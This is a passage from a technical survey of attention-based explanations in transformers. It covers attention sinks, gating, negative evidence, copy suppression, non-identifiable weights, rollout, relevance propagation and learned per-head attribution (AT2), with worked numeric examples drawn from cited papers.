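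One of Wang's experiments also shows that a value vector's length is a poor guide to its content. He trained a model with a gate that lets long value vectors through and suppresses short ones, then added unrelated material, mostly from other texts, to the shortest vectors. Small additions harmed this model less than a model with ordinary attention, but larger ones harmed it more because they made the vectors long enough to pass the gate. The larger additions raised its prediction error by 4.40 nats (the usual unit for such errors), compared with 2.63 for ordinary attention. The error rose by only 0.26 nats in a model whose gate responds to a vector's direction.

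### Why so much weight falls on the first token

Softmax weights always sum to 1, so an attention head must assign its full weight even when nothing in the text is relevant. Many language models learn to put that weight on the first token and to make that token's value vector small. Xiao and colleagues named this an attention sink in 2023.

*Gated Attention for Large Language Models* (Qiu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports that in a language model with 15 billion parameters, the first token received 46.7 per cent of the attention on average across all layers, and 83 per cent in one layer.

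Which word comes first makes little difference to the sink. In *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (2026), Sun, Canziani and colleagues put every token in the vocabularies of seven Llama and Qwen models in first position. In every model, over 98 per cent of the tokens produced the extremely large internal values that usually accompany a sink, but they rarely did so in later positions. The first token can attend only to itself, so an attention layer applies the same transformation to it in every text. The model then rescales the vectors that contain these extreme values, which makes the vectors, and therefore their keys, nearly identical. A heatmap that highlights "The" at the start of a sentence probably reflects the word's position rather than its meaning.

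### A sink as a volume control

A sink can have a large effect without contributing any content. Fu, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Attention Sink Forges Native MoE in Attention Layers*, write the output of a head whose sink has a value vector of zero as

(1 − sink weight) × (weighted sum of the other value vectors)

where the other weights have been rescaled to sum to 1. Suppose that the sink has a weight of 0.9 and that two other inputs have weights of 0.06 and 0.04 and pushes of 2 and 1. They contribute 0.12 and 0.04, for a total of 0.16. Without the sink, their weights would be 0.6 and 0.4, and the total would be 1.6. The sink adds nothing to the score, but removing it multiplies every other contribution by ten. It works like a volume control, and each head can set the volume separately at each position.

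A measure of contributions gives this sink a score of zero, while a deletion test could rank it as the most important input in the row. Both results are correct because the tests measure different things. A third test sets the sink's value vector to zero and leaves all the weights unchanged, which removes the sink's content without changing the scale of the other inputs' contributions.

Fu and colleagues ran this third test on two language models and averaged the results over nine benchmarks:

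| Model | Unchanged | First token's value set to zero in heads with strong sinks | Set to zero in all heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 70.36 | 70.38 | 64.10 |
| Qwen3-14B | 66.91 | 67.09 | 65.90 |

The heads with strong sinks, which give the first token more than 75 per cent of their attention on average, seem to get no useful content from it. Fu and colleagues call the drop in the last column "negligible". That is hard to accept for the smaller model, because its score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, fell from 75.42 to 50.27. Some of the heads that attend less to the first token apparently do use its content, so a moderate weight on that token is a better sign of useful content than a large one.

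This fits a distinction Wang reports from Fesser and colleagues (2026) between sinks that let a head do nothing and sinks that broadcast information to other positions. A sink's value vector isn't always close to zero. In Wang's 124-million-parameter model, it was 42 per cent as long as the value vectors at later positions.

Dropping the first token (the sink) from a heatmap and rescaling the remaining weights to sum to 1 hides how much total weight each head gave to the other tokens. Suppose one head puts 0.95 on the sink and 0.05 on "the", while another puts 0.05 on the sink and 0.95 on "waste". Without rescaling, the averages over both heads are 0.025 for "the" and 0.475 for "waste", which is 19 times as much. After rescaling, each head has a weight of 1 on its word, so both words average 0.5.

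The problem is likely to be common, because Fu and colleagues found that a minority of heads were highly active in each model they examined, while many others were nearly inactive. The imbalance was greater in larger models. An average over rescaled heads would count the nearly inactive heads as much as the active ones.

Other tokens can also attract unwanted weight, and punctuation marks often do. Fu and colleagues point out that punctuation marks frequently collect information from the words before them, so they are not necessarily empty. Fu and colleagues suggest looking instead for positions with a large weight and a short value vector. Kobayashi and colleagues' correction gives such positions a low score, which correctly reflects how little content they add but ignores their effect on the size of the output.

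### Gates that replace the sink

If the sink exists because a head can't produce an output of zero, a model that can turn its heads down directly shouldn't need one. Qiu and colleagues tested this by adding a gate, a number between 0 and 1 that multiplies the head's output. The model computes the gate from the vector at the current position. They tried several designs:

| Gate | Attention on the first token | Average value of the gate |
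|---|---|---|
| None | 46.7% | |
| One for each coordinate of each head's output | 4.8% | 0.116 |
| One for each head | 7.3% | 0.172 |
| Shared by all heads | 30.1% | 0.271 |
| Applied to the value vectors instead of the output | 29.7% | 0.221 |
| The same for every input | 36.4% | 0.335 |
| Restricted to values between 0.5 and 1 | 45.1% | 0.653 |

The first two gates remove most of the sink because they can shut one head at one position and leave the others open. A gate on the value vectors can't do this, since it treats a vector the same way whichever position attends to it. Qiu and colleagues say that shared gates and gates on the value vectors do not reduce attention to the first token, but in their figures each reduces it by about a third.

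Sun and colleagues found the same pattern in models with 7 billion parameters that they trained from scratch. They report a sink ratio, the share of heads with a large average weight on the sink, so their percentages are not comparable with Qiu and colleagues' figures. The ratio was 46.0 per cent without a gate, 4.5 per cent with a gate for each coordinate, and 6.4 per cent with a gate for each head. With gates that did not depend on the model's current vectors, it was between 31 and 44 per cent. They conclude that the sink is a learned substitute for a gate, and that it helps some heads concentrate on nearby text.

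Their other experiments support the second part of this conclusion. When they trained the model only on predictions with at least 1,024 tokens of context, the sink ratio fell to 13.0 per cent, but the perplexity (a measure of prediction error) stayed at 10.1. The gated models had perplexities of 10.0 and 10.1. Models can therefore predict text equally well even if one has sinks in nearly half of its heads and another has almost none.

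Heatmaps of gated models look cleaner than those of ordinary models, but they don't show how strong the output is. In an ordinary model, a reader can judge that strength from the weight on the sink. In a gated model, it depends on a separate number, the gate, and a word's contribution is its weight times its value times the gate. A word with a weight of 0.6 may contribute a lot if the gate is at 0.9 and almost nothing if it is at 0.01. In Qiu and colleagues' most effective design, the average gate value is 0.116, so a typical gate lets through only about an eighth of a coordinate's value.

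OpenAI's gpt-oss models use another replacement for the sink, an extra term in the softmax that has a learned score but no token and a value of zero. The weights on the real tokens then sum to less than 1, and the head's output shrinks by the missing share. According to Wang, this term takes 34 to 48 per cent of the attention in gpt-oss-20b. Such a term doesn't always replace the sink completely. Fu and colleagues note that DeepSeek-V4 has a similar one, but its first token can still receive substantial attention.

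Wang also trained small models with and without this term. The 124-million-parameter model gave the term 31 per cent of its attention. Without the term, the first token received only 6 per cent, so most of the unwanted attention must have gone elsewhere. The shortest quarter of the value vectors received 36 per cent of the attention without the term and 20 per cent with it. This suggests that an ordinary model can spread unwanted attention over many positions with short value vectors, in which case hiding the first token would remove only a small part of it.

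### Large weights with the wrong sign

Attention weights are never negative, so a heatmap can't distinguish evidence for an answer from evidence against it. Liu, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking Attention-Model Explainability through Faithfulness Violation Test*, measured how often this misleads. Their test takes the input with the largest score, ignoring the sign, and removes it. If f(x) is the probability of the predicted answer, the removal changes it by

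ΔC = f(x) − f(x without the input)

An explanation fails the test if its score and ΔC have opposite signs. For attention, this means the model became more confident in its answer after losing the input with the most weight. Liu and colleagues removed inputs in three ways (deleting them, masking their attention, and replacing them with a blank) and averaged the results. The table gives the percentage of failures for Yelp reviews, AG News articles, and VQA 2.0 questions about images.

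| Score given to each input | Yelp | AG News | VQA 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | 31 | 28 | 40 |
| Attention × gradient | 2 | 3 | 6 |
| Attention × size of the gradient | 15 | 7 | 25 |
| Attention × sign of the gradient | 16 | 18 | 27 |

The gradient measures how much the prediction would change if the attention weight rose slightly. In the worked example at the start of this section, with the other weights held fixed, the gradient equals the push. Attention times gradient therefore gives the contributions of 0.035, 0.40 and −0.40. It includes the two things the weight leaves out, which probably explains why it does so much better.

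Liu and colleagues emphasise the sign. Their example is a negative review that mentions both "good service" and "horrible garbage", which raw attention treats as the same kind of evidence. But in their results, using the size of the gradient reduced failures slightly more than using its sign did on Yelp and VQA 2.0, and much more on AG News. Multiplying by the size can't make a score negative, so it can help only by changing which input ranks first. The largest raw attention weight is therefore often on the wrong input, in addition to having no sign.

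Kobayashi and colleagues' correction, which multiplies attention by the length of the vector, doesn't solve the problem, because the result still can't be negative. Liu and colleagues found that both raw attention and the corrected version failed in about 40 per cent of cases on two of the models that answer questions about images.

But the test ignores the size of the effect. In the worked example, the first input passes because deleting it lowers the score from 0.035 to 0. If its push were −0.05 instead of 0.05, deleting it would raise the score from −0.035 to 0 and it would fail, though the input hardly matters in either case. Some failures may also involve inputs that supported the answer, but less strongly than the rest did, like the one with a push of 1 in the two-input example. So the 28 to 40 per cent is probably not the share of predictions in which the top input contributed negatively.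 Liu and colleagues also acknowledge that removing an input can disturb the model in other ways, which is why they used three methods.

Standard faithfulness tests mostly miss this problem. Liu and colleagues compared groups of predictions with different rates of failure and found that comprehensiveness and sufficiency were similar across the groups. Those tests remove or keep many inputs at a time, so the effect of one input with the wrong sign can disappear in the total. A heatmap can score well on comprehensiveness even when the input it highlights most strongly counted against the answer.

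Liu and colleagues also found that almost every explanation method failed more often as they added layers to their text classifiers. Even attention times gradient did worse on the two transformers they tested than on simpler models. Those transformers are small by current standards, so this method may work less well in today's language models.

### Heads that suppress the word they attend to

Some heads systematically lower the score of the word that has their largest weight. In *Copy Suppression*, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023) studied one such head in layer 10 of GPT-2 Small, counting from zero. If earlier layers favour a word that has already occurred in the text, the head attends to that occurrence and makes the word less likely. This stops the model from being too confident that the text will repeat itself. McDougall and colleagues attribute 76.9 per cent of the head's effect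 to this mechanism. The mechanism also explains why other researchers had found heads that consistently favoured the wrong answer in narrow tasks.

Suppose a model must continue "All's fair in love and". Earlier layers give "love" a score of 4, because they tend to repeat words from the text, and give "war" a score of 3. The suppressing head puts a weight of 0.6 on "love", whose value vector, before weighting, would lower the score of "love" by 3. The head therefore contributes 0.6 × −3 = −1.8, which reduces the score of "love" to 2.2, and the model predicts "war".

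The head lowered the score of "love" and did nothing to raise the score of "war". The answer still depends on the weight on "love", because without that weight the model would have answered "love". But someone who sees "love" highlighted in a heatmap next to the answer "war" will probably conclude, wrongly, that the head connected the two words.

Copy suppression can also distort ablation tests. If someone ablates the copying heads that gave "love" its score of 4, the suppressing head no longer has a favoured word to suppress, so its −1.8 disappears too. The final score of "love" drops from 2.2 to 0, so the test measures the copying heads' contribution as 2.2 when it was actually 4.

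## Does a weight on a position refer to the word at that position?

A weight on a position refers to the word at that position only in the first layer. From the second layer on, it refers to the model's vector at that position, which already contains information from other words. Multiplying the weight by the value vector, as in the last section, gives the position's contribution, but it doesn't show which words that contribution came from.

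### Three words and two layers

Suppose a model has two layers with one attention head each. It reads "not very good" and classifies the text from its final vector at the third position. That position has these attention weights:

| | Position 1 ("not") | Position 2 ("very") | Position 3 ("good") |
|---|---|---|---|
| First layer | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Second layer | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.8 |

In the first layer, the third position, "good", collects information mostly from "not", so its vector represents something like a negated "good". In the second layer, this position puts 0.8 of its attention on itself, and so on a vector that includes the negation from the first word. A heatmap of the second layer would highlight "good" next to the answer "negative", and a reader might wrongly conclude that the model treats "good" as a negative word.

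*On Identifiability in Transformers* (Brunner, Liu and colleagues, 2019) measured this mixing in BERT by how strongly each internal vector responds to small changes in each input word. The word at a vector's own position accounted for a median of 30.6 per cent of the total response after the first layer, 14.4 per cent after the sixth and 10.7 per cent after the last. An even split over the 58 tokens of an average text would give each token 1.7 per cent, so a vector's own word still matters far more than a typical word. But in the last two layers, 30 per cent of the vectors responded more to some other word than to their own. Much of the contribution from other words came from close neighbours, so a large weight in a late layer may be a better guide to a phrase than to a single word.

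Brunner and colleagues also trained a linear map to recover the original word from each vector in the last layer. It picked the right word out of the text 93 per cent of the time. The word's identity is therefore still in the vector, but a head that attends to the vector may not use it.

### Different weights, same output

Even if every vector stood for exactly one word, a head's output might not determine its weights. Brunner and colleagues call attention weights identifiable if only one set of weights could have produced the head's output, and they prove that this fails for long enough texts. Four inputs with two-dimensional value vectors are enough to show why:

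| Input | Value vector | First set of weights | Second set of weights | Effective attention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (2, 1) | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.237 |
| 2 | (1, 2) | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.237 |
| 3 | (2, 2) | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.316 |
| 4 | (1, 1) | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.158 |
| Output | | (1.5, 1.5) | (1.5, 1.5) | (1.5, 1.5) |

The second set moves 0.6 of the weight from the first two inputs to the last two. The output stays the same because the first two value vectors add up to (3, 3), and so do the last two. The weight changes that cancel out in this way form a null space.

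In general, to leave a head's output unchanged, n weights must satisfy one equation for each of the output's d coordinates and one more that fixes the sum of the weights. This leaves at least n − d − 1 independent ways to change them. Softmax weights are never exactly zero, so a small enough change keeps them all positive. BERT's value vectors have 64 coordinates, so alternatives exist for inputs of 66 tokens or more, and at 512 tokens there are at least 447 independent ways to change a row of weights. These alternatives preserve the head's entire output, so every later layer computes the same thing, whereas Jain and Wallace's alternative weights only had to keep the final prediction nearly the same.

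Bhardwaj, Majumder and colleagues (2021) object in *More Identifiable yet Equally Performant Transformers for Text Classification* that the proof ignores how a head computes its weights. Each query and key has 64 coordinates, so the score matrix has a rank of at most 64, meaning that all its rows are combinations of the same 64 rows or fewer. They took film reviews of 66 to 128 tokens, constructed 1,000 alternative weight matrices for each, and calculated the scores that would produce them. All of these score matrices had a rank above 64, so the head could not have produced any of the alternatives.

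Those alternatives were random, so a targeted search might find some that the head can produce, and Bhardwaj and colleagues accept that the weights are still not always unique. Their objection resembles Wiegreffe and Pinter's reply to Jain and Wallace. It is relevant to which weights the head could have computed, but it makes no difference to the later layers, which receive the same output either way.

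Bhardwaj and colleagues also built single-layer classifiers with value vectors long enough to rule out alternative weights for texts of up to about 380 tokens. With keys of the usual length, this design classified 87.7 per cent of IMDB reviews correctly, compared with 80.3 per cent for the ordinary design. The gain may come from its additional parameters, but unique weights evidently don't have to make a small model less accurate.

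To remedy this, Brunner and colleagues subtract the part of the weights that the value vectors cancel, and call the rest effective attention. In the example, both sets of weights have the same effective attention, but its largest entry is on the third input, which had a weight of only 0.1 in the first set. Of all the sets of weights that give the same output, effective attention has the smallest sum of squares, so it gives more weight to inputs whose value vectors are long and point the same way as the output. It is unique, but it isn't what the head computed, and its entries can be negative and need not sum to 1. *On Explaining with Attention Matrices* (2024) proposes a variant called efficient attention, which is unique and still a probability distribution.

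*Effective Attention Sheds Light On Interpretability* (Sun and Marasović, 2021) tested whether the correction changes what people would see in BERT. Sun and Marasović used a classifier to sort attention matrices by their visual pattern. On a collection of paraphrases, 31.8 per cent of the ordinary matrices had vertical stripes, which mostly indicate attention to separator tokens. With effective attention, 13.0 per cent did. Punctuation also lost weight, while nouns and verbs gained. The token that BERT uses for classification kept its weight, although Brunner and colleagues had expected that weight to fall.

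The drop in vertical stripes is larger than expected. Brunner and colleagues give an average length of 58 tokens for texts from the same collection, and there is normally nothing to subtract at 64 tokens or fewer. The length here may have included the blank padding tokens that fill short texts up to a fixed length.

### Tracing weights back to the words

Effective attention still describes a single layer. Abnar and Zuidema (2020), in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, combine the weights of successive layers to estimate how much of each original word reaches a given vector. Their two methods, attention rollout and attention flow, both allow for the residual connection, through which a layer adds the information it collects to the vector that was already there. They give the two parts equal shares:

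A = 0.5 × W + 0.5 × I

Here W is the matrix of attention weights, averaged over heads, and I is the identity matrix, which passes each vector on unchanged. Rollout multiplies the matrices of all layers, which for two layers means A₂A₁. To apply this to "not very good", suppose that each position can attend only to itself and to earlier positions, and that "very" splits its attention equally in the first layer:

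| | Position 1 ("not") | Position 2 ("very") | Position 3 ("good") |
|---|---|---|---|
| First layer, from position 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| First layer, from position 2 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0 |
| First layer, from position 3 | 0.40 | 0.05 | 0.55 |
| Second layer, from position 3 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.90 |
| Rollout for position 3 | 0.42 | 0.08 | 0.50 |
| Flow for position 3 | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.55 |

The rollout value for "not" is the sum over all routes from that word to the final vector: 0.05 × 1 + 0.05 × 0.25 + 0.90 × 0.40 = 0.42. In the second layer alone, "not" had a weight of 0.1.

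Attention flow treats the entries as pipe capacities and computes the largest amount that could flow between the final vector and each word. A route can carry no more than its narrowest pipe, so "not" gets 0.05 + 0.05 + 0.40 = 0.50. The method computes each word's flow separately, so the values don't have to sum to 1.

Abnar and Zuidema tested rollout and flow on a six-layer transformer that predicts whether the next verb should be singular or plural, as after "the key to the cabinets". They ranked the words by how much the probability of the right answer changed when each was replaced with a blank, then compared this ranking with the rankings from attention. For the last layer, the rank correlation was 0.29 for raw attention, 0.71 for rollout and 0.70 for flow.

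Raw attention scored 0.69 in the first layer, 0.10 in the second and −0.11 in the third. This fits the explanation that the weights become misleading as the vectors stop representing single words. On a sentiment model based on DistilBERT, however, all three methods correlated only weakly with gradients, at 0.09 for raw attention in the last layer, 0.13 for rollout and 0.14 for flow.

Both methods treat a weight as the share of information that moves, as if all value vectors were equally long and equally relevant to the answer. They also leave out the feed-forward layers, which process each position separately and can strengthen or erase what attention brought there. Without the fixed half for the residual connection, the rollout value for "not" would be 0.79 and "not" would rank first. Abnar and Zuidema warn that both methods favour the first tokens in models where each position attends only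 to earlier ones, and attention sinks probably make this worse.

### Passing relevance through the whole network

Rollout gives the same map whichever answer someone wants to explain. Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) instead starts from the score of one answer. It divides that score among the parts of the layer below, in proportion to what each part supplied, and repeats this down to the input. If a neuron has a relevance of 2 and received 3 from one input and 1 from another, those inputs get 1.5 and 0.5. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) counts rollout and relevance propagation as the two standard attribution methods for transformers.

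The total relevance stays the same from layer to layer, as in WaX. Transformers need additional rules. A head multiplies weights by values, and both depend on the input, so a method has to decide how to divide the credit between them. Residual connections can also produce very large shares. If one branch supplies 101 and the other −100, their sum is 1, and each branch gets a share about a hundred times as large as the total. According to *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025), early implementations for transformers also skipped the feed-forward blocks.

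Chefer, Gur and Wolf (2020), in *Transformer Interpretability Beyond Attention Visualization*, rescale the relevance at these points so that the total is preserved and neither branch's share exceeds that total. They multiply each attention weight's relevance by its gradient for the chosen answer, set negative products to zero, and average over the heads. They add the identity matrix and multiply the results across layers, as in rollout. The resulting map depends on the chosen answer but still can't show evidence against it.

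They tested the method on 50,000 photographs with a vision transformer, which treats square patches of an image as its tokens. They masked the pixels step by step and measured how many photographs the model still classified correctly. The scores are the area under the accuracy curve, in per cent:

| Method | Most relevant pixels masked first (lower is better) | Least relevant pixels masked first (higher is better) |
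|---|---|---|
| Raw attention, last layer | 23.99 | 45.55 |
| Rollout | 20.05 | 53.10 |
| Standard LRP | 41.94 | 43.49 |
| Chefer and colleagues | 17.03 | 54.16 |

The standard rules did worse than raw attention, so passing relevance through the whole network helps only if the rules suit the architecture. A simplified version of Chefer and colleagues' method, which used only the attention layer nearest the output, scored 18.01 on the first test. Most of the gain over raw attention therefore came from weighting that layer by relevance and gradient, and tracing attention through the earlier layers added only about one point.

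In *AttnLRP*, Achtibat, Hatefi and colleagues (2024) derived rules for the softmax and for the product of weights and values in large language models. The method scores internal vectors as well as input tokens, and it takes about as much computation as one backward pass, the calculation that produces gradients. Achtibat and colleagues report that it was more faithful than the alternatives on LLaMA 2, Mixtral 8x7b, Flan-T5 and vision transformers. *Mitigating Multimodal LLMs Hallucinations via Relevance Propagation at Inference Time* (2026) uses its rules to score tokens.

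Chen, Plaat and van Stein (2026) argue in *Every Component Is a Lookup* that different propagation rules give different scores and that there is no way to tell which rule is better. Their own method holds the attention weights fixed and traces credit back through queries, keys and values, so it accounts for both why a head attended to a position and what it collected there. Giving these three routes equal weight is still a choice. They also found that parts of GPT-2's first layer received a lot of credit whether or not the prompt contained the task under study, so a large share of the credit doesn't prove a causal role.

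### Which pairs of words make two texts similar?

The same idea can explain a similarity score. A Siamese encoder turns each of two texts into a single vector with the same network, and the dot product of the vectors measures how similar the texts are. If a method can write each text's vector as a sum of contributions from its words, the dot product becomes a sum over pairs of words:

similarity = (Σᵢ uᵢ) · (Σⱼ vⱼ) = Σᵢⱼ uᵢ · vⱼ

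Here uᵢ is what word i contributed to the first text's vector through all the layers, and vⱼ is the equivalent for the second text. Suppose the texts are "good film" and "bad film". Let "good" contribute (1, −1) and "film" (2, 1) to the first vector, and let "bad" contribute (0, 1) and "film" (2, 0) to the second. The similarity of 6 then breaks down as follows:

| | "bad" | "film" |
|---|---|---|
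| "good" | −1 | 2 |
| "film" | 1 | 4 |

In the pairwise attribution, the two occurrences of "film" account for most of the similarity, and the pair "good" and "bad" lowers it. A matching matrix looks much the same, but its entries compare contextual vectors, so the entry for "good" and "bad" could be high because both vectors contain information about "film". The pairwise attribution assigns that information to "film", so it shows how much each pair of words contributes to the similarity, which a matching matrix only appears to show.

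Eberle and colleagues (2020) compute the word contributions by relevance propagation, with a method called BiLRP. Möller, Nikolaev and Padó (2023) instead use gradients accumulated between a neutral reference text and the real one. The two methods can disagree because a transformer isn't a linear function of its words, so its output can be divided among them in more than one way. Phrases like "not bad" also remain a problem, because either method has to assign the words' joint effect to one of them or split it between them.

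Pairwise attribution could also work inside a matching model. In ColBERT, it could divide the similarity between the vectors for "come" and "released" among all the words that contributed to them. It doesn't work directly for models that read both texts together, because their score isn't a dot product of two separate vectors.

### When earlier output carries the information

When a language model writes several sentences, its own earlier sentences become input for the later ones. They can pass on information from the prompt, much as the vector at "good" passed on the negation. Suppose the prompt is "Ann buys three boxes of four eggs. She breaks two." The model writes "She bought 12 eggs" and then "10 are left". An attribution method might give these direct influences:

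| | First prompt sentence | Second prompt sentence | "She bought 12 eggs" |
|---|---|---|---|
| "She bought 12 eggs" | 0.9 | 0.1 | |
| "10 are left" | 0 | 0.2 | 0.8 |

Methods that explain an answer in terms of its prompt usually use only the answer's own row and discard the influence of earlier output. Walker and Ewetz (2025), in *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs*, call this row attribution. In the example, row attribution would identify only the sentence about breaking two eggs.

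Their method, CAGE, keeps the discarded influences and builds a graph with an arrow from each sentence to every later one that the model generated. (Its nodes are pieces of text, unlike the graphs of internal features in a later section.) It sets negative influences to zero, rescales each row to sum to 1, and adds up all the routes from the prompt to the answer. The first sentence then gets 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72, and the second gets 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.28. If A is the matrix of direct influences, the total influences are

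A + A² + A³ + … = A(I − A)⁻¹

where each power of A covers routes with one more step.

Walker and Ewetz combined CAGE with five attribution methods and tested it on Llama 3 and Qwen 3 models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. They replaced prompt sentences with end-of-text markers, starting with the highest-scoring, and measured how quickly the probability of the original output fell. CAGE did better than row attribution in all 80 comparisons in their main results. The average improvement was 11 per cent on long-document questions and listing facts from the prompt, and 16 per cent on mathematics problems. The "up to 40%" in their abstract comes from a different test, which checks whether every relevant prompt sentence in the mathematics problems gets a roughly equal share.

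The choice of attribution method often mattered more than the graph. These are results for the 8-billion-parameter Qwen model on the long-document questions, where lower is better:

| Attribution method | Row attribution | CAGE |
|---|---|---|
| Attention × integrated gradients | 0.383 | 0.369 |
| Replacing sentences, change in the output's probability | 0.305 | 0.230 |
| Replacing sentences, change in all next-token probabilities | 0.249 | 0.236 |

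Integrated gradients add up gradients along a path from a blank input to the real one. The attention-based method did worse with CAGE than either of the other methods did without CAGE. The graph only passes on the influences it is given, so it doesn't correct a poor estimate of which sentence affected which. The comparison also somewhat favours the other two methods, because they score sentences by replacing them, as the test does.

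Walker and Ewetz describe CAGE as an abstraction that doesn't directly represent the model's internal computation. Setting negative influences to zero hides any sentence that made the output less likely. Rescaling has the same drawback as the softmax, because the influences on each generated sentence always add up to 1, even if the sentence hardly depended on the prompt or the earlier output.

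## How well do attention weights predict the effect of removing an input?

Attention weights averaged over all heads are often poor predictors of the effect of removing an input. They predict it much better when some heads count more than others, but researchers have to remove inputs thousands of times to learn which heads should count more. Whether this is worthwhile depends on how it compares with the several attribution methods that estimate the same effect without attention weights.

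### Why use attention at all?

Bastings and Filippova (2020), in *The elephant in the interpretability room*, ask both sides of the debate that began in 2019 why attention should be used to explain predictions when attribution methods exist. In most papers in that debate, the goal was to find the inputs that mattered most to a prediction, apparently for a developer who needs a faithful answer. Attribution methods are designed for this, and they usually follow the whole computation from the input words to the output, whereas an attention weight comes from one point in the middle. Bastings and Filippova find it ironic that researchers judge attention by comparing it with gradients, because if gradients are the standard, a developer could use them instead. They also cite Ding and colleagues, who found that attribution methods aligned words better than attention did in machine translation, where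 attention heatmaps began.

Bastings and Filippova challenge only people who use attention to score inputs. They accept that it may be useful for other purposes and to other users.

Attention weights take almost no extra computation, because the model computes them anyway. Bastings and Filippova argue that gradients are also easy to compute, since they take one line of code and one backward pass. That argument was convincing for a classifier that reads a review and gives one answer, but a reasoning model can write thousands of tokens, and a user may want an explanation of every step. *Real-Time Visual Attribution Streaming in Thinking Model* (Kang, Han and colleagues, 2026) timed both methods on a model with 8 billion parameters that reasons about images. Gradients took 2.8 seconds for every ten tokens, and averaged attention took 0.02 seconds.

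Obtaining the weights sometimes takes extra computation, because efficient software such as FlashAttention never stores the full matrix and a developer has to recompute the relevant rows. Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry (2025), in *Learning to Attribute with Attention*, found that their attention-based method was still more than twice as fast as one forward pass (a single run of the model) and eight times as fast as one backward pass.

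### One coefficient per head

Cohen-Wang and colleagues first observe that the weights of some attention heads are much more informative than those of others. In their example, Phi-3.5-mini reads a report of an American football game and writes that a kicker made three field goals, of 27, 21 and 25 yards. One head in layer 19 puts large weights on these three numbers in the report, while heads in layers 6 and 25 attend to parts that seem unrelated to the sentence. Averaging the weights across all heads gives the highest score to a seemingly arbitrary token.

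Their method, Attribution with Attention or AT2, gives each head its own coefficient. The score of a source s, which can be a token, a sentence or a passage, is

score(s) = Σₕ θₕ aₕ(s)

Here aₕ(s) is the attention that head h gives to the source, summed over the source's tokens and averaged over the tokens of the generated sentence, and θₕ is the head's coefficient. A model with 32 layers of 32 heads has 1,024 coefficients. Training starts with all of them equal, which makes the method equivalent to averaging attention across the heads.

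Cohen-Wang and colleagues find the coefficients in four steps:

1. They take 2,000 prompts and let the model answer each one.
2. They make 32 altered copies of each prompt, dropping every token of the context with a probability of one half. To drop a token, they mask it so that no head in any layer can attend to it.
3. They run the model on each copy and record how probable a sentence of the original answer now is.
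4. They add up the scores of the tokens that remain in each copy, and adjust the coefficients until these sums correlate as closely as possible with the recorded probabilities, converted to log odds.

This takes about 64,000 runs of the model. Afterwards, scoring a new answer requires no ablation.

Suppose a model has two heads and reads three passages, and that ablations on many prompts have shown that only the second head is a good guide:

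| | First passage | Second passage | Third passage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight from the first head | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Weight from the second head | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.2 |
| Averaged attention | 0.45 | 0.40 | 0.15 |
| Score with coefficients of 0 and 1 | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.2 |

Averaged attention ranks the first passage highest, while the learned score ranks the second passage highest. A reader could not tell from the weights alone which ranking to believe.

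AT2 gives each head the same coefficient for every text, so it can discount a head that usually contributes little, but it can't discount a single large weight on a short value vector. The score also includes only direct attention from the generated sentence to a source. If an answer depends on "not" because the vector at "good" already encodes the negation, the weight is on "good" rather than "not". Cohen-Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the weights miss the effects of interactions between input tokens.

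They also point out that attention contributes to the probabilities of all the words the model could output, not just the one it chooses. If a model gives "cat" a probability of 0.5 and "dog" 0.4, it probably attends to evidence for both. When it writes "cat", some of the largest weights may therefore fall on the evidence for "dog".

### How well the learned scores work

Cohen-Wang and colleagues use two measures. The first removes the k highest-scoring sources and records the drop in the log-probability of the generated text:

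Top-k drop = log p(text with all sources) − log p(text without the top k)

If the probability falls from 0.5 to 0.05, the drop is log 10, or about 2.3. Here k is 5. The second measure is the rank correlation, across many random removals of sources, between the summed scores of the remaining sources and the actual probability of the text. The top-k drop is more relevant for someone who looks only at the highlighted inputs, since the rank correlation also depends on how a method orders the unimportant ones.

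They tested Llama-3.1-8B and Phi-3.5-mini on news summaries and three sets of questions about texts. They also tested DeepSeek-R1-Qwen-7B, a small reasoning model, to find out which parts of its written reasoning influenced its final answer. They used 400 examples from each of the six data sets.

AT2 consistently did better than averaged attention and gradients. A method that fits separate scores for every answer needs at least 32 ablations per answer to do about as well as AT2. Averaged attention did especially badly on Phi-3.5-mini. Earlier work by some of the same researchers had found that averaging worked well for some models and very badly for others, so a developer who averages the heads can't tell whether it works for their model without running some ablations.

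AT2 performed about as well when its coefficients were learned from a general collection of instructions as when they were learned from the task itself. But the heads with the largest coefficients were concentrated in the middle layers in Phi-3.5-mini and spread more evenly across layers in the other two models, so a rule such as "use the middle layers" would not have worked for all three.

These results show that attention weights contain usable information about what an output depended on. They do little to justify the usual heatmap, because ablations were needed to learn which heads to use. AT2 is better described as a fast way to predict ablations. Its training takes 64,000 runs, so it uses less computation than running 32 ablations per answer only after roughly 2,000 answers.

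AT2's advantage over gradients doesn't fully answer Bastings and Filippova either, because they base their case mainly on methods that measure an input's actual contribution. Cohen-Wang and colleagues scored each source by the size of its gradients, which Bastings and Filippova call sensitivity. If an output is 10x + y, with x at 0.01 and y at 2, the gradients are 10 and 1 but the contributions are 0.1 and 2. Multiplying each gradient by its input gives the contributions in this example.

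Cohen-Wang and colleagues also used the scores to select passages for HotpotQA, where answering each question requires two passages that are mixed in with irrelevant ones. They kept only the highest-scoring passages and asked the model again. Across 4,000 questions, this improved the answers more than selecting passages by averaged attention or by 32 ablations did. But better answers don't prove that the scores explain the model faithfully. If a model got its first answer from an irrelevant passage, a faithful score would rank that passage highly, and keeping it could preserve the mistake.

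### Images in reasoning models

Kang and colleagues applied the same idea to models that write long chains of reasoning about an image. They grouped image patches with similar visual features into regions, typically 16 to 128 per image. They then averaged each head's attention over a region and fit one coefficient per head, again using 2,000 examples and 32 random ablations per example. Training took about 4.5 hours on one graphics processor.

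The table gives their averages over five kinds of task for Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking. AttnLRP is the relevance-propagation method from the previous section, and TAM builds its maps from the model's internal activations.

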